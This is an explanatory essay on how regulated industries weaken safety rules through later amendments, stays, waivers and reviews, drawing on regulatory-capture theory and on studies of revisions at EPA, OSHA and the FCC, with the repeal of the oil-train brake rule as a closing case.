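# How regulated industries weaken safety rules through later revision, and what this means for AI safety law

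## What rule revision is and what counts as capture

Governments often write safety rules after a disaster, while the press and the public are paying attention. Officials then keep changing those rules for years, and few people outside the regulated industry follow the changes. Some changes fix mistakes in the original rules, while others remove protections, sometimes because the regulated firms asked for the change.

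*Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017), a study of three American agencies, defines a revision as any later published rule that modifies the original ("parent") rule, adds to it or retracts part of it. The definition excludes guidance and decisions in individual cases. It works for counting published rules but is too narrow for judging whether a safety rule has weakened, because a postponed deadline or an exemption for one firm can matter as much as new wording. A wider definition includes any later change to what the rule requires, whether by statute, regulation, correction, deadline or exemption. The agencies in the study revised most of their rules at least once, so a revision is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

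Much lobbying happens earlier, when firms try to soften a bill before legislators vote on it, but that is a separate subject because a bill's content is not yet settled. Once a rule has been adopted, anyone can compare its old and new texts to see what firms no longer have to do. The parent rule is only a point of comparison, though, and it can be a poor one. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began by adopting a batch of existing consensus standards in one hurried proceeding to meet a deadline from Congress. Nearly all the parent rules that Wagner and colleagues found OSHA revising were already second versions of those standards. Loosening a rule that the agency had never examined for itself may well improve it.

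### The layers of a rule

In an invented case, a solvent warehouse burns down, and Congress passes a safety law for sites that store more than 10 tonnes of solvent. Under that law, an agency issues a regulation requiring operators to test their gas detectors every 30 days. The regulation refers to an engineering society's standard for the gas level at which a detector must sound. The rule can now change in five places.

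| Layer | Who holds the pen | A change at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress raises the limit from 10 tonnes to 50, and smaller sites drop out |
| Agency regulation | The agency, usually with White House review of important rules | The agency changes 30 days to 90 |
| Guidance | The agency alone | Officials tell inspectors to accept a detector's automatic self-check as a test |
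| Technical standard | A committee of the engineering society, whose new edition the agency may adopt | The committee raises the alarm level and the agency adopts the new edition |
| Waiver | An agency official | The official excuses one named operator from testing for two years |

After all five changes the regulation still obliges operators to test their gas detectors. Somebody searching for a repeal would find none.

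Congress leaves much of the detail to agencies, mainly because they have the technical expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). A valid agency regulation binds firms just as a statute does, but Congress still has the final say. It can amend the statute, overturn a single regulation through a fast-track resolution, or forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing it, which leaves the rule's text unchanged but the rule unenforced.

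Agencies use guidance to explain how they read a rule or plan to apply it, and they can issue it without asking the public first. But Wagner and colleagues point out that an agency will have difficulty changing a rule's substance through guidance and will need to change the text itself. Private bodies typically write technical standards, and engineers from the affected firms often sit on their committees. The standards gain legal force when an agency writes them into a regulation, as OSHA did with its first rules.

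A waiver is official permission not to follow a rule that remains in force, and it can be broad. In July 2026 the US Secretary of Homeland Security waived more than thirty statutes, including the Clean Water Act, for border barriers along a stretch of Texas, as the newsletter Federal Limits (2026) reported in *Administrative Procedure Burden*. That case exempted the government's own construction, but a waiver can also exempt a firm.

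### Notice and comment

American agencies make most of their regulations by notice and comment, a procedure Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its legal authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may then send written comments, typically for at least 30 days. The agency has to consider the comments and answer the significant ones when it publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews rules classed as "significant" before they are proposed and again before they are made final. People harmed by a rule can challenge it in court, and a judge may strike it down if it is arbitrary, if it exceeds the agency's powers, or if the agency skipped a required step.

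To weaken a rule by amending or rescinding it, an agency must formally go through the same process it used to make the rule, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*.

Under the good cause exception, however, an agency may skip notice and comment where it finds the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Attorney General's manual of 1947 gives the example of the aviation board changing its safety rules immediately after accident investigators discover a danger. Courts have mostly treated the exception as an emergency measure of this kind, but its wording does not limit it to tightening rules, and the word "unnecessary" allows it to cover amendments that an agency regards as minor. Wagner and colleagues describe the exception as particularly attractive for revisions because an agency can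 sometimes use it to avoid lengthy analysis, White House review and any serious threat of a lawsuit.

Agencies that skip the proposal stage often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. The word "interim" can mislead, because agencies had never finalised about 60 percent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s, according to a 2020 count cited by Hart-Curran and Kranz. The other common form is the direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. This saves time on routine matters, but it also means that an amendment nobody notices becomes binding.

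How often agencies skip notice and comment depends on which rules one counts. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers major rules, roughly those with the largest economic effect, from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies published 1,177 of them and issued 128, about 11 percent, as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal. The pandemic accounts for 55 of the 128. Major rules made up only 4 percent of the more than 27,000 rules published in that period, and the audit did not examine the other 96 percent, where small technical amendments mostly fall. A tally by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which Hart-Curran and Kranz also cite, covered final rules of every size from late January to July 2025 and found that about 31 percent had no notice and comment. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend.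 The evidence of a change in policy is firmer at the Department of Health and Human Services, which in March 2025 ended its practice, dating from 1971, of inviting comment on rules about grants, benefits and contracts even though the Act exempts those rules from the requirement.

### From Stigler's thesis to a definition of capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler thought firms would try to use the state's power to coerce to get four things: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products or in favour of complementary ones, and price-fixing. Firms usually prefer control over entry to cash, because every newcomer would claim a share of a subsidy. One of the article's examples is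 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase never appears in it. They also fault Stigler for making little effort to distinguish legislators from agency officials, who work under different pressures.

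Stigler's capture thesis is wrong as a general law. Cass Sunstein, who headed the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, called it "a kind of fairy tale" in ProMarket, the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The Department of Transportation issued the 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras despite strenuous opposition from car companies and a projected cost of more than $600 million a year. Sunstein granted that Stigler had noticed something real, and the economist Sam Peltzman, in a 2021 ProMarket essay, was more exact about where the theory holds. Industries resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the health and safety regulation of the 1970s, but once those regimes existed, the same industries usually played a prominent part in what the agencies did. In Peltzman's view, capture theory explains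 how regulation operates much better than how it begins, so the years after adoption are the natural place to look for capture.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) later gave a usable definition. It describes capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Under this definition, the shift must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition covers both the law and its application, so it can fit a legislature as well as an agency, but it excludes a single concession. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to state a version of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken. They do not choose between defining the public interest as what citizens repeatedly vote for and defining it as what a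 welfare calculation recommends.

In Stigler's account, airlines wanted more regulation because it kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which organised firms make a rule less strict, or cheaper to comply with, than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. Firms may weaken the rule's wording, application or enforcement. Carpenter and Moss's examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. This preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower one's, removed the state rules for those banks without any state repealing them.

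In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive pressure is now probably much more common than the other kind, because so much modern regulation deals with health, safety and the environment and few agencies still oversee a single industry. This is an informed guess, not based on a count. A single revision can also combine both kinds. If an agency tightens a standard but exempts every existing plant, only newcomers bear the cost.

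Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express as an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its costs and *η* the smallest net benefit that would justify having it. The rule is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Let *C* be the loss that capture causes. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* ≥ *η* and strong otherwise. If benefits are 100, costs are 60 and *η* is zero, a loss of 25 still leaves the public 15 better off than with no rule, while a loss of 50 leaves it 10 worse off. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Where it is corrosive, they suggest replacing the whole arrangement, since simply abolishing it would finish the weakening that the firms began.

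### Influence and benefit without capture

A firm that files a comment and gets a rule changed has influenced the agency, but has not necessarily captured it. Notice and comment exists partly to allow such influence, because firms know things about their own plants that officials do not. An industry's satisfaction with the outcome does not prove capture either. Even Stigler's statistics are ambiguous. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where railway hauls were longer, and Stigler inferred that railways fought trucks hardest on the short routes where the two competed. Carrigan and Coglianese relay Carpenter's innocent explanation that sparsely populated states have longer hauls and also fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger.

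After the large textile firms had met OSHA's limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also stay unchanged because of inertia, because the political system makes any change difficult, or because the public supports it. To diagnose capture, they require evidence that the industry knowingly pushed for the outcome, as well as a motive and a benefit. They admit that this strict standard will miss some real capture.

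Scholars are even more hesitant to call a change capture when it comes through elections. When voters repeatedly elect legislators who promise lighter regulation, the resulting statute has a democratic legitimacy that a quiet agency decision lacks. Legislatures can be captured too, but the term applies less readily to their statutes than to agency decisions.

Because capture requires intent, a weak rule that officials adopted carelessly, or because they sincerely believed a one-sided account of the risk, is not capture, though it may expose workers to the same danger. In the solvent example, an amendment moving the tests from every 30 days to every 90 would read the same and save the operators money whatever the reason for it. If failure records show that detectors stay accurate for 90 days, the agency has corrected an excessive rule. But if the operators knew that detectors fail after 60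 days, withheld the records and lobbied for 90, they have knowingly weakened the rule against the public interest, and a pattern of such changes would be capture.

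## Why regulated firms gain an advantage after a rule is adopted

The operators in the solvent example would save money every year if the agency required detector tests every 90 days instead of every 30. People living near the warehouses would each face a little more risk, and most of them would never hear of the amendment. This imbalance is the starting point for most theories of why firms do better after a rule is adopted than before.

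### A few large winners and many small losers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. A political victory benefits everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is stronger in a large group, where one person's effort makes less difference.

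Suppose that weakening a safety rule would gain ten firms $50 million each and cost 100 million people $10 each (these numbers are invented). The firms would gain $500 million and the public would lose $1 billion, a net loss of $500 million. A campaign to stop the change might cost $5 million, or five cents a person. But a citizen who spends an evening reading the proposal has probably given up more than $10 worth of time, and a letter from them is unlikely to change the outcome. A single firm could pay for a $5 million lobbying campaign alone and still come out $45 million ahead if it worked.

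In his essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Sam Peltzman describes two disadvantages that consumers face. First, they are "rationally ignorant", in Anthony Downs's term, because they could save too little to justify the effort of learning about a regulation. Second, those who do learn about it must still organise before any politician will notice. Firms know what is at stake, and over the years they also learn how to deal with the agency that regulates them.

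Agency officials do not run for election, so regulated firms have to influence them in other ways. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) describes several. Legislators whom an industry supports can give the agency a weak mandate, slow procedures or a smaller budget, and the White House can appoint an administrator who is hostile to the agency's mission. Officials may favour the industry because they hope to get a job in it. Even those who want to protect the public may favour the industry's position if regulated firms supply most of the information they see.

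If organisation alone decided outcomes, few safety rules would pass. Shapiro gives three reasons why some do: officials are not purely self-interested, public interest groups have found sponsors to pay for their work, and some politicians win votes by defending the interests of people who have not organised.

### How attention fades

A crisis makes that last route much easier. The law professor John Coffee argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that "political entrepreneurs" take on the work of organising a scattered public after a financial crash. When the crisis subsides, the better organised groups regain their dominance.

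*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) explains why public concern about a problem rarely lasts. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. They gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and require sacrifices from large groups, often including themselves. Some become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, usually while a newer problem is causing alarm. The issue then gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

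Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting to watch. Industrial safety often fits this description because accidents injure relatively few people, customers benefit from cheaper products, and a plant that runs without an explosion is not newsworthy.

Still, Downs thought that the programmes and agencies created at the cycle's peak "almost always persist" and often keep some effect. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, including welfare and transportation, organisational activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. But Peters and Hogwood counted agencies that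 the government founded, replaced or abolished. This does not measure how strict the rules were, since an agency can survive for decades while its rules get weaker.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gets its way less often as an issue's salience, the attention the public and the press pay to it, rises. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate takeovers, a subject most voters ignored, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians had little to gain by opposing the managers and tended to defer to their expertise.

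The public can pay much more attention to one part of a field than to another. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, observes that after Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme nobody could have proposed repealing the regulation of mutual funds. But banks could easily lobby over the definition of a "systemically important" institution, because the exact cut-off means nothing to most people.

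A lack of political attention sometimes protects a rule. Legal Planet's *On the advantages of being out of the political spotlight* (2011) predicted that committee chairs in the House of Representatives would struggle to get attention for hearings on environmental issues. Businesses that wanted weaker pollution rules tended to favour the Republicans, who often prioritised social and fiscal questions. Inattention probably protects rules best against changes that need a vote in Congress, because an agency can amend a technical rule without competing for time on the legislative calendar.

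### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

Coffee combines the collective-action problem and fading attention in a pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis produces a reform law, agencies implement it half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and finally the legislature cuts back the law. On this account, much of the weakening happens before the legislature changes the law.

Coffee traces the pattern back to the South Sea Bubble, a British share mania that collapsed in 1720. Parliament banned joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter, and the ban lasted until the Industrial Revolution and the railways required massive amounts of capital. After the crash of 1929, the US Congress passed new securities laws and the Glass-Steagall Act, which barred commercial banks from underwriting securities. Those laws remained largely unchanged for about half a century, until regulators began loosening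 them in the 1980s. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, began to be weakened within a few years.

The curve describes a sequence of events but cannot be used to predict when a rule will weaken, because the intervals range from a few years to roughly a century. In the oldest example, Coffee notes that the South Sea Company itself supported the ban because it wanted to eliminate competition. This looks more like entry-barrier capture than an angry public defeating an industry, so the example fits the curve poorly.

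Coffee argues that Dodd-Frank was weakened quickly because its goal, to stop one bank's failure from bringing down others, is a "political orphan". Even groups that normally speak for investors, such as pension funds and unions, may side with the banks, because tighter rules can reduce lending and employment. Other safety rules may lose support in the same way if they raise prices or eliminate jobs for the people they protect.

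Some of the cutting back is justified. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to full audits of companies' internal controls, and Coffee accepts that these were too costly for smaller companies. Regulators and Congress soon relaxed the requirement. The law professor Roberta Romano argues from such cases that laws passed in a crisis should expire unless legislators renew them.

### Whether agencies weaken with age

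An older theory attributes the change to the agency's ageing. *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein, 1955) described a life cycle for regulatory commissions, from gestation and youth to maturity and old age. *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) summarises how the decline is supposed to happen. A reform movement wins the creation of an agency and benefits from its early policies, then gradually fades. The industry is then the only group still rewarding politicians for what the agency does, and it turns the agency to its own benefit.

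An agency's age alone is a poor predictor of regulatory capture. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, examined eight regulatory agencies over their entire lifetimes and found that they did not necessarily lose political support, become more captured or grow more rigid as they aged.

Weingast kept the idea that agencies follow political support, but his "political cycles" model allows the process to reverse. In it, politicians respond to the groups that affect their chances of election, so an agency moves towards the industry when the mass movement fades and can move back if voters start to care again. Weingast tested the model on agency budgets, reasoning that an agency spends more when it serves unorganised groups than when it serves organised firms. The model fitted better than its rivals in four of five areas, including workplace safety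 and nuclear power, but no model explained the Food and Drug Administration. The results are tentative, and a budget is only indirect evidence of whom an agency serves.

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models a political principal (such as Congress), a regulator and a regulated firm. Because the firm and the regulator deal with each other repeatedly in the model, they can keep up an exchange of favours that no court would enforce.

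A simplified example, with invented numbers and not taken from Martimort, shows how repeated dealings with regulators can lead a firm to keep its promises. A firm has promised a lenient regulator a later reward that will cost $2 million. Breaking the promise saves the firm $2 million once, but later regulators stop being lenient, which costs it $1 million a year from the following year. If a dollar next year is worth *δ* dollars today, future leniency is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) million dollars today. The firm keeps its promise if that is at least $2 million, which requires *δ* to be at least two-thirds. At *δ* = 0.9, future leniency is worth $9 million, so the firm pays the reward. At *δ* = 0.5, it is worth $1 million, so the firm breaks its promise.

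In Martimort's model, the long-run outcome also depends on how the three parties value the future and what information they have. The design of regulatory institutions affects how hard it is to make and keep side deals, which Martimort calls "transaction costs". Capture can therefore grow over an agency's life, but only under certain conditions. Later, *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) suggested that a firm may prefer promising regulators future jobs to paying secret bribes. Other regulators can see whom the firm hires, which gives them reason to believe that it rewards leniency.

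### How much of the time a rule stays strong

If rules can recover as well as weaken, their long-run strength depends on how often each happens. Suppose a rule is either strong or weak. Each year, a strong rule becomes weak with probability *p*, and a weak rule becomes strong again with probability *q*. Let *s* be the share of years in which the rule is strong. Over a long period, the rule weakens about as often as it recovers, so *s* × *p* = (1 − *s*) × *q*, which gives *s* = *q*/(*p* + *q*).

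Suppose a strong rule has a 10 percent chance of being weakened each year (*p* = 0.10) and a weak rule has a 5 percent chance of being strengthened (*q* = 0.05). A strong period then lasts ten years on average and a weak one twenty, so the rule is strong one-third of the time. Halving *p* or doubling *q* would raise that share to one-half. With the original numbers, a rule that is strong when adopted has a 63 percent chance of being strong five years later and a 46 percent chance after ten. Anyone who judges the rule by its first few years will therefore probably overestimate its durability.

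Bernstein's one-way decline corresponds to *q* = 0, where every rule eventually becomes weak and stays weak. In 2018, Coffee thought European financial rules were better insulated than American ones because no single party could dominate the European Union, so both reform and retreat moved more slowly there. In this calculation, however, halving both *p* and *q* leaves the long-run share at one-third, because slower institutions protect a strong rule for longer but also take longer to repair a weak one.

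Neither probability is likely to stay constant in practice. If Downs is right, *q* jumps after a disaster and *p* rises as the public loses interest. But *p* might also fall as a rule gets older.

### Why some reforms last

The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms after they became law in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). Some lasted because firms had invested in complying with them or built their business around them, and so had reasons to defend them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many tax breaks, created few such supporters, and Congress later restored much of what it had removed.

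The ten-firm example shows how investment can change a firm's interests. Suppose equipment accounts for $45 million of each firm's $50 million compliance cost. Once a firm has bought the equipment, a weaker rule saves it only $5 million and may help a rival that has not yet spent anything. The large textile firms that stopped contesting OSHA's cotton dust limits after meeting them fit this pattern. By the same reasoning, firms gain the most from an amendment or a postponement before the compliance deadline, when they have not yet spent the money. Their opposition may return when the equipment wears out.

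A law can also create new interest groups that defend regulation. Wansley (2019) describes how powerful industries blocked regulation of climate change, air bags and toxic waste until legislation changed the balance of power among interest groups. The new groups stood to profit from regulation in the long run, and the dominant industries did not see the threat early enough to stop it.

Organised interests can lose, too, when the existing arrangement becomes too expensive for everyone else. In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman served on a government committee that wanted more competition in rail and road freight. Truckers and their union lobbied against the plan, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, had it dropped. By 1975 inflation was a serious political problem and the government was covering the losses of a bankrupt railway.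 Ford, now president, revived the plan, and within about five years every item on the committee's agenda was law.

Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, questions whether industries and legislators still have relationships lasting enough for capture to deepen. Before the 1970s, seniority kept the same committee chairs in Congress for many years, so a chair could promise an industry favourable treatment and expect steady political support in return. In 1952, for instance, Congress amended the aviation law to forbid discounts that airlines offered through independent ticket agents. In the early 1970s, the Democratic caucus allowed chairs to be replaced by secret ballot, and power spread to subcommittees, staff and individual members. Congress could no longer supply an amendment whenever an industry wanted one, and regulation became "less relational and more episodic".

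Mahoney thinks the industries have kept their advantage. They now try to get favourable wording into large omnibus bills, and between those bills they watch for proposed rules, comment on them and meet agency staff. Mahoney also sees jobs after leaving government as a form of payment. Roughly 5 percent of retiring senators became lobbyists in 1976, and nearly 60 percent did by 2012. These figures cannot show that any senator did a favour in return. Agencies also write more of the rules than they used to. By Mahoney's count, the statutes the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces contained about 2.8 times as many words in 2018 as in 1970, while the Commission's own regulations contained about 3.7 times as many. More of the detail a firm might want to change is therefore now in rules the agency can amend without a vote in Congress.

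## Small amendments, petitions and scheduled reviews

American agencies amend their rules far more often than most accounts of rulemaking suggest. Wagner and colleagues traced the published revisions since the mid-1970s in four regulatory programmes, one at OSHA, one at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and two at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They found 462 revisions to a set of 183 parent rules. The agencies had revised 73 percent of the parent rules at least once, and the revised rules averaged about three and a half revisions each.

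| Programme | What the rules cover | Parent rules | Revised at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, air toxics | Factories' emissions of hazardous pollutants | 81 | 67 (83%) |
| EPA, chemical testing | Toxicity tests that manufacturers must run | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| OSHA, health and safety | Toxic substances, machinery and building sites | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| FCC, broadcasting | Television and low-power radio stations | 41 | 23 (56%) |

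EPA had to write its original rules by legal deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that the rush left more to fix later. They chose the programmes because they differed from one another, so the rates do not describe federal regulation as a whole. The count also gives every revision the same weight, although one OSHA rule accumulated 189 changes over 361 pages and other revisions corrected a single word.

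Only about a third of the revisions went through notice and comment. For another quarter, the agency heard from outsiders in another way, such as through a petition or a chance to object after publication. Other researchers have found that between 48 and 65 percent of all federal final rules went through notice and comment. Some of that gap is no cause for concern, because revisions tend to be smaller than new rules.

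### Corrections, direct final rules, stays and consent orders

Agencies label their own revisions and seldom explain the choice. The most common label was "final rule", which usually meant a substantial change made through notice and comment, and the second most common was "correction".

Many corrections were trivial, such as one OSHA issued to change "of" to "or" in a table heading. But another OSHA correction changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on lift-slab construction, in which builders cast concrete floors at ground level and jack them up into place. This turned advice into a legal duty. OSHA argued that it never writes "should" in its regulations, so the word was a drafting error and no public comment was needed. A "technical" amendment to its asbestos rule also made that rule stricter, by removing disposable respirators as an option. EPA, by contrast, narrowed a rule for aluminium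 recycling plants when it corrected a punctuation error.

EPA issued more than a fifth of its air toxics revisions as direct final rules, which take effect unless someone objects. Sometimes it published an ordinary proposal on the same day so that it would not have to restart the process if someone objected. EPA withdrew one direct final rule, on solvent cleaning, after two adverse comments, both from industry.

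In 1999 EPA used a direct final rule to exempt a class of solvent-cleaning machines from a federal permit programme without first inviting comment. The agency had a reasonable justification, because states could already exempt these machines but had no authority to do so on Indian reservations. Businesses there would have faced permit requirements that their competitors avoided. But the exemption was one of many exemptions and postponed deadlines in the same rule over about a decade. Wagner and colleagues judge that the changes tended to favour industry, individually and in total, and treat the sequence as an example of firms gradually weakening the protection a statute was meant to give.

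An administrative stay temporarily suspends all or part of a rule. Stays made up more than a fifth of OSHA's revisions. OSHA's formaldehyde rule required employers to warn workers about the chemical, which can cause cancer, but White House reviewers thought the requirement might conflict with a law on paperwork. While OSHA and the reviewers argued, OSHA stayed that part of the rule at least seven times in about three years. It also stayed part of its asbestos rule for six years while it gathered evidence on whether the rule should cover certain related minerals. Such a stay lets an agency enforce the settled parts of a rule while it studies the rest, but the people the suspended part would have protected have to wait.

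Consent orders were the least visible method. EPA's chemical test rules set which toxicity tests manufacturers must run and by what date. A manufacturer that wanted a different method or more time could ask EPA, apparently by letter, fax or telephone. After the two sides negotiated, EPA confirmed the agreement in a letter and the manufacturer went ahead. EPA then published the year's changes together, often printing only the new words. In one entry, EPA reported that it had approved nitrogen as a diluting gas and a treatment time of 18 to 19 hours, without giving the previous requirements or its reasons for changing them. Some notices appeared a year or more after the agreement, when the tests might already be over.

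Nearly three-quarters of the revisions to the chemical test rules were made this way, and 75 percent of the revisions gave manufacturers more time. Extensions usually lasted about a year, but repeated extensions sometimes added up to five or six years. EPA revised its 1987 test rule for fluoroalkenes, a family of industrial chemicals, five times in six years, never with notice and comment. Manufacturers had asked for four extensions of the deadline, and EPA also altered the tests. Each set of changes looked minor, but Wagner and colleagues compared the final text with the original and concluded that the combined effect was significant and that all the pressure had come from industry.

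### How far the good cause exception stretches

For changes like these, agencies usually rely on the word "unnecessary" in the good cause exception. Courts agree that correcting typing errors qualifies, but they disagree about modest substantive changes and postponements. Some judges have required comment before an agency delays a rule indefinitely, while agencies have often been able to make short delays without it.

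Few people sue over a small amendment. In 1995 the law professor Ronald Levin reported that nobody had ever challenged one of EPA's direct final rules in court.

The exception allows an agency to make a large change through a series of small ones. In the solvent example, an agency that wanted to move detector tests from every 30 days to every 90 would probably have to invite comments. If it instead made six amendments that each added ten days, it could describe each one as minor. Wagner and colleagues argue that the law makes this possible and that small steps reduce an agency's risk of a lawsuit, but they do not claim that agencies plan revisions this way.

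### Why agencies revise their rules

Wagner and colleagues sort revisions into four types by purpose. Agencies revise rules to correct errors, to develop policy in stages, to clarify or change a policy after hearing how it works in practice, and to adapt to new conditions. One revision can serve several of these purposes.

Mine safety regulators worked in stages. They granted 52 exceptions for a type of high-voltage mining machine, then used that experience to write general criteria in 2010. Fisheries regulators adapted by relaxing limits on catching swordfish in one region after the limits had allowed the population to recover. Clarifying a rule can close a loophole as well as open one. While trying to spare makers of hydrochloric acid from duplicate requirements, EPA had accidentally left leaks from their storage tanks without any federal regulation. It fixed this through notice and comment,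 and received only two written comments, from the American Chemistry Council and Dow Chemical. Later research addresses how much comments matter, including a follow-up by Wagner, West and colleagues (2021), *Deliberative Rulemaking*.

The coders read the agency's own explanation in the Federal Register to find out who had prompted each revision. Most often the agency named no outside party. Informal requests from interest groups and formal petitions were the next most common prompts. American law lets anyone petition an agency to amend a rule, even the day after the agency finishes it. Petitions at the FCC often came from several groups with opposing views, while at OSHA usually only one group filed.

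Courts prompted few revisions, but these included some of the larger ones. They played a part in four of the six OSHA and FCC rules that Wagner and colleagues examined closely. Labour groups had gone to court over two of the three OSHA rules, so industry's organised opponents can evidently use later revision too. A change of president seemed to matter less, as OSHA's notice-and-comment revisions did not rise sharply in the two years after a new administration arrived.

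These findings about triggers are the least reliable in the study. An agency has reasons not to mention pressure from the White House or Congress, and a revision that it presents as its own idea may have begun with a phone call from a firm. The figures therefore probably understate outside influence, but nobody can tell by how much.

### Whether the revisions weakened the rules

Wagner and colleagues did not measure the direction of change in their main study, but in a pilot exercise they classified individual changes as more or less demanding. A high proportion of the changes to EPA's chemical test rules dropped requirements, relaxed them or extended deadlines. A smaller majority of OSHA's changes did the same. They could not classify most of the FCC's changes, and the rest split about evenly.

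Nobody had checked the quality of this coding when it was published. It also did not measure how much each change mattered, so a one-month extension and the loss of a major protection could each count once. New evidence may justify a weaker rule, so the direction of a change does not show whether it was justified. The pilot gives reason to suspect drift in programmes where industry is the only organised participant, but it cannot be used to estimate how much protection the public lost.

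Because the merit of a revision is hard to code, Wagner and colleagues propose judging the procedure instead, by asking whether the agency explained the change and whether people with opposing interests had a real chance to examine it. By this test, the FCC did best and the chemical test rules did worst. They speculate that the FCC was more open because broadcasters and their rivals were organised and watching each other. A sound process makes bad changes easier to catch, but some may still get through.

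### Scheduled reviews

More than 99 percent of the revisions arose outside the formal programmes that require agencies to review old rules. Every president since Jimmy Carter has ordered such reviews. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 also requires agencies to review, every ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. Agencies must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has drawn, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how technology and other conditions have changed. Banking regulators have their own ten-year review.

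Formal review clearly played a small part, but the "more than 99 percent" figure probably overstates how small. Congress separately told EPA to revisit its air toxics standards every eight years, and Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the revisions in that programme came from those reviews.

In these programmes, agencies do return to their rules after writing them, although supporters of look-back requirements often assume that they forget them. Wagner and colleagues conclude that firms hardly need another procedure for removing burdens, since agencies already respond to their complaints. They propose aiming formal reviews at areas where the people a rule protects are poorly organised, and having agencies look for rules that should be stricter. They also warn that a review without extra money takes staff away from other work. In 2008, just after finishing one round on ozone, the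 head of EPA asked Congress to drop the requirement to revisit limits on common air pollutants every five years, but Congress refused.

Christopher Walker, a law professor who reviewed the study in 2017 for the online journal Jotwell, thought the same data could support more formal review. If interest groups distort informal revision, he argued, agencies need a systematic process to counter them. If interest groups do not distort it, and agencies already review their rules well, a formal process should add little work for those agencies and would help any that review their rules poorly. The second argument underestimates the work, since even a well-run agency would have to re-examine rules that nobody has complained about. The first is stronger, but only if the review covers what the public has lost as well as what firms have paid.

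### The train-brake rule

A formal review can also end in repeal. In 2015, after a series of trains carrying oil and ethanol derailed and caught fire, the US Department of Transportation required electronically controlled brakes on certain trains hauling flammable liquids. Conventional freight trains brake in response to a change in air pressure that travels from car to car, and a train may be well over a mile long. Electronic brakes act on all the cars at once. The Regulatory Review's *Putting the Brakes on Crude Oil Train Regulation* (2019) cites a 2006 report in which federal railway regulators found that these brakes stopped trains faster and reduced the risk of derailment.

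Later in 2015 Congress ordered the department to have the brakes tested, redo its analysis and repeal the requirement if the benefits did not exceed the costs. This was a one-time review of a single rule, not part of a regular cycle. The department announced in December 2017 that it intended to repeal the requirement and did so in September 2018, before the 2021 deadline for installing the brakes. It argued that the brakes cost more than they were worth. Fleishman (2018), in *Trump Rolls Back Train-Braking Rule Meant to Keep Oil Tankers from Exploding*, described the repeal as one the industry supported.

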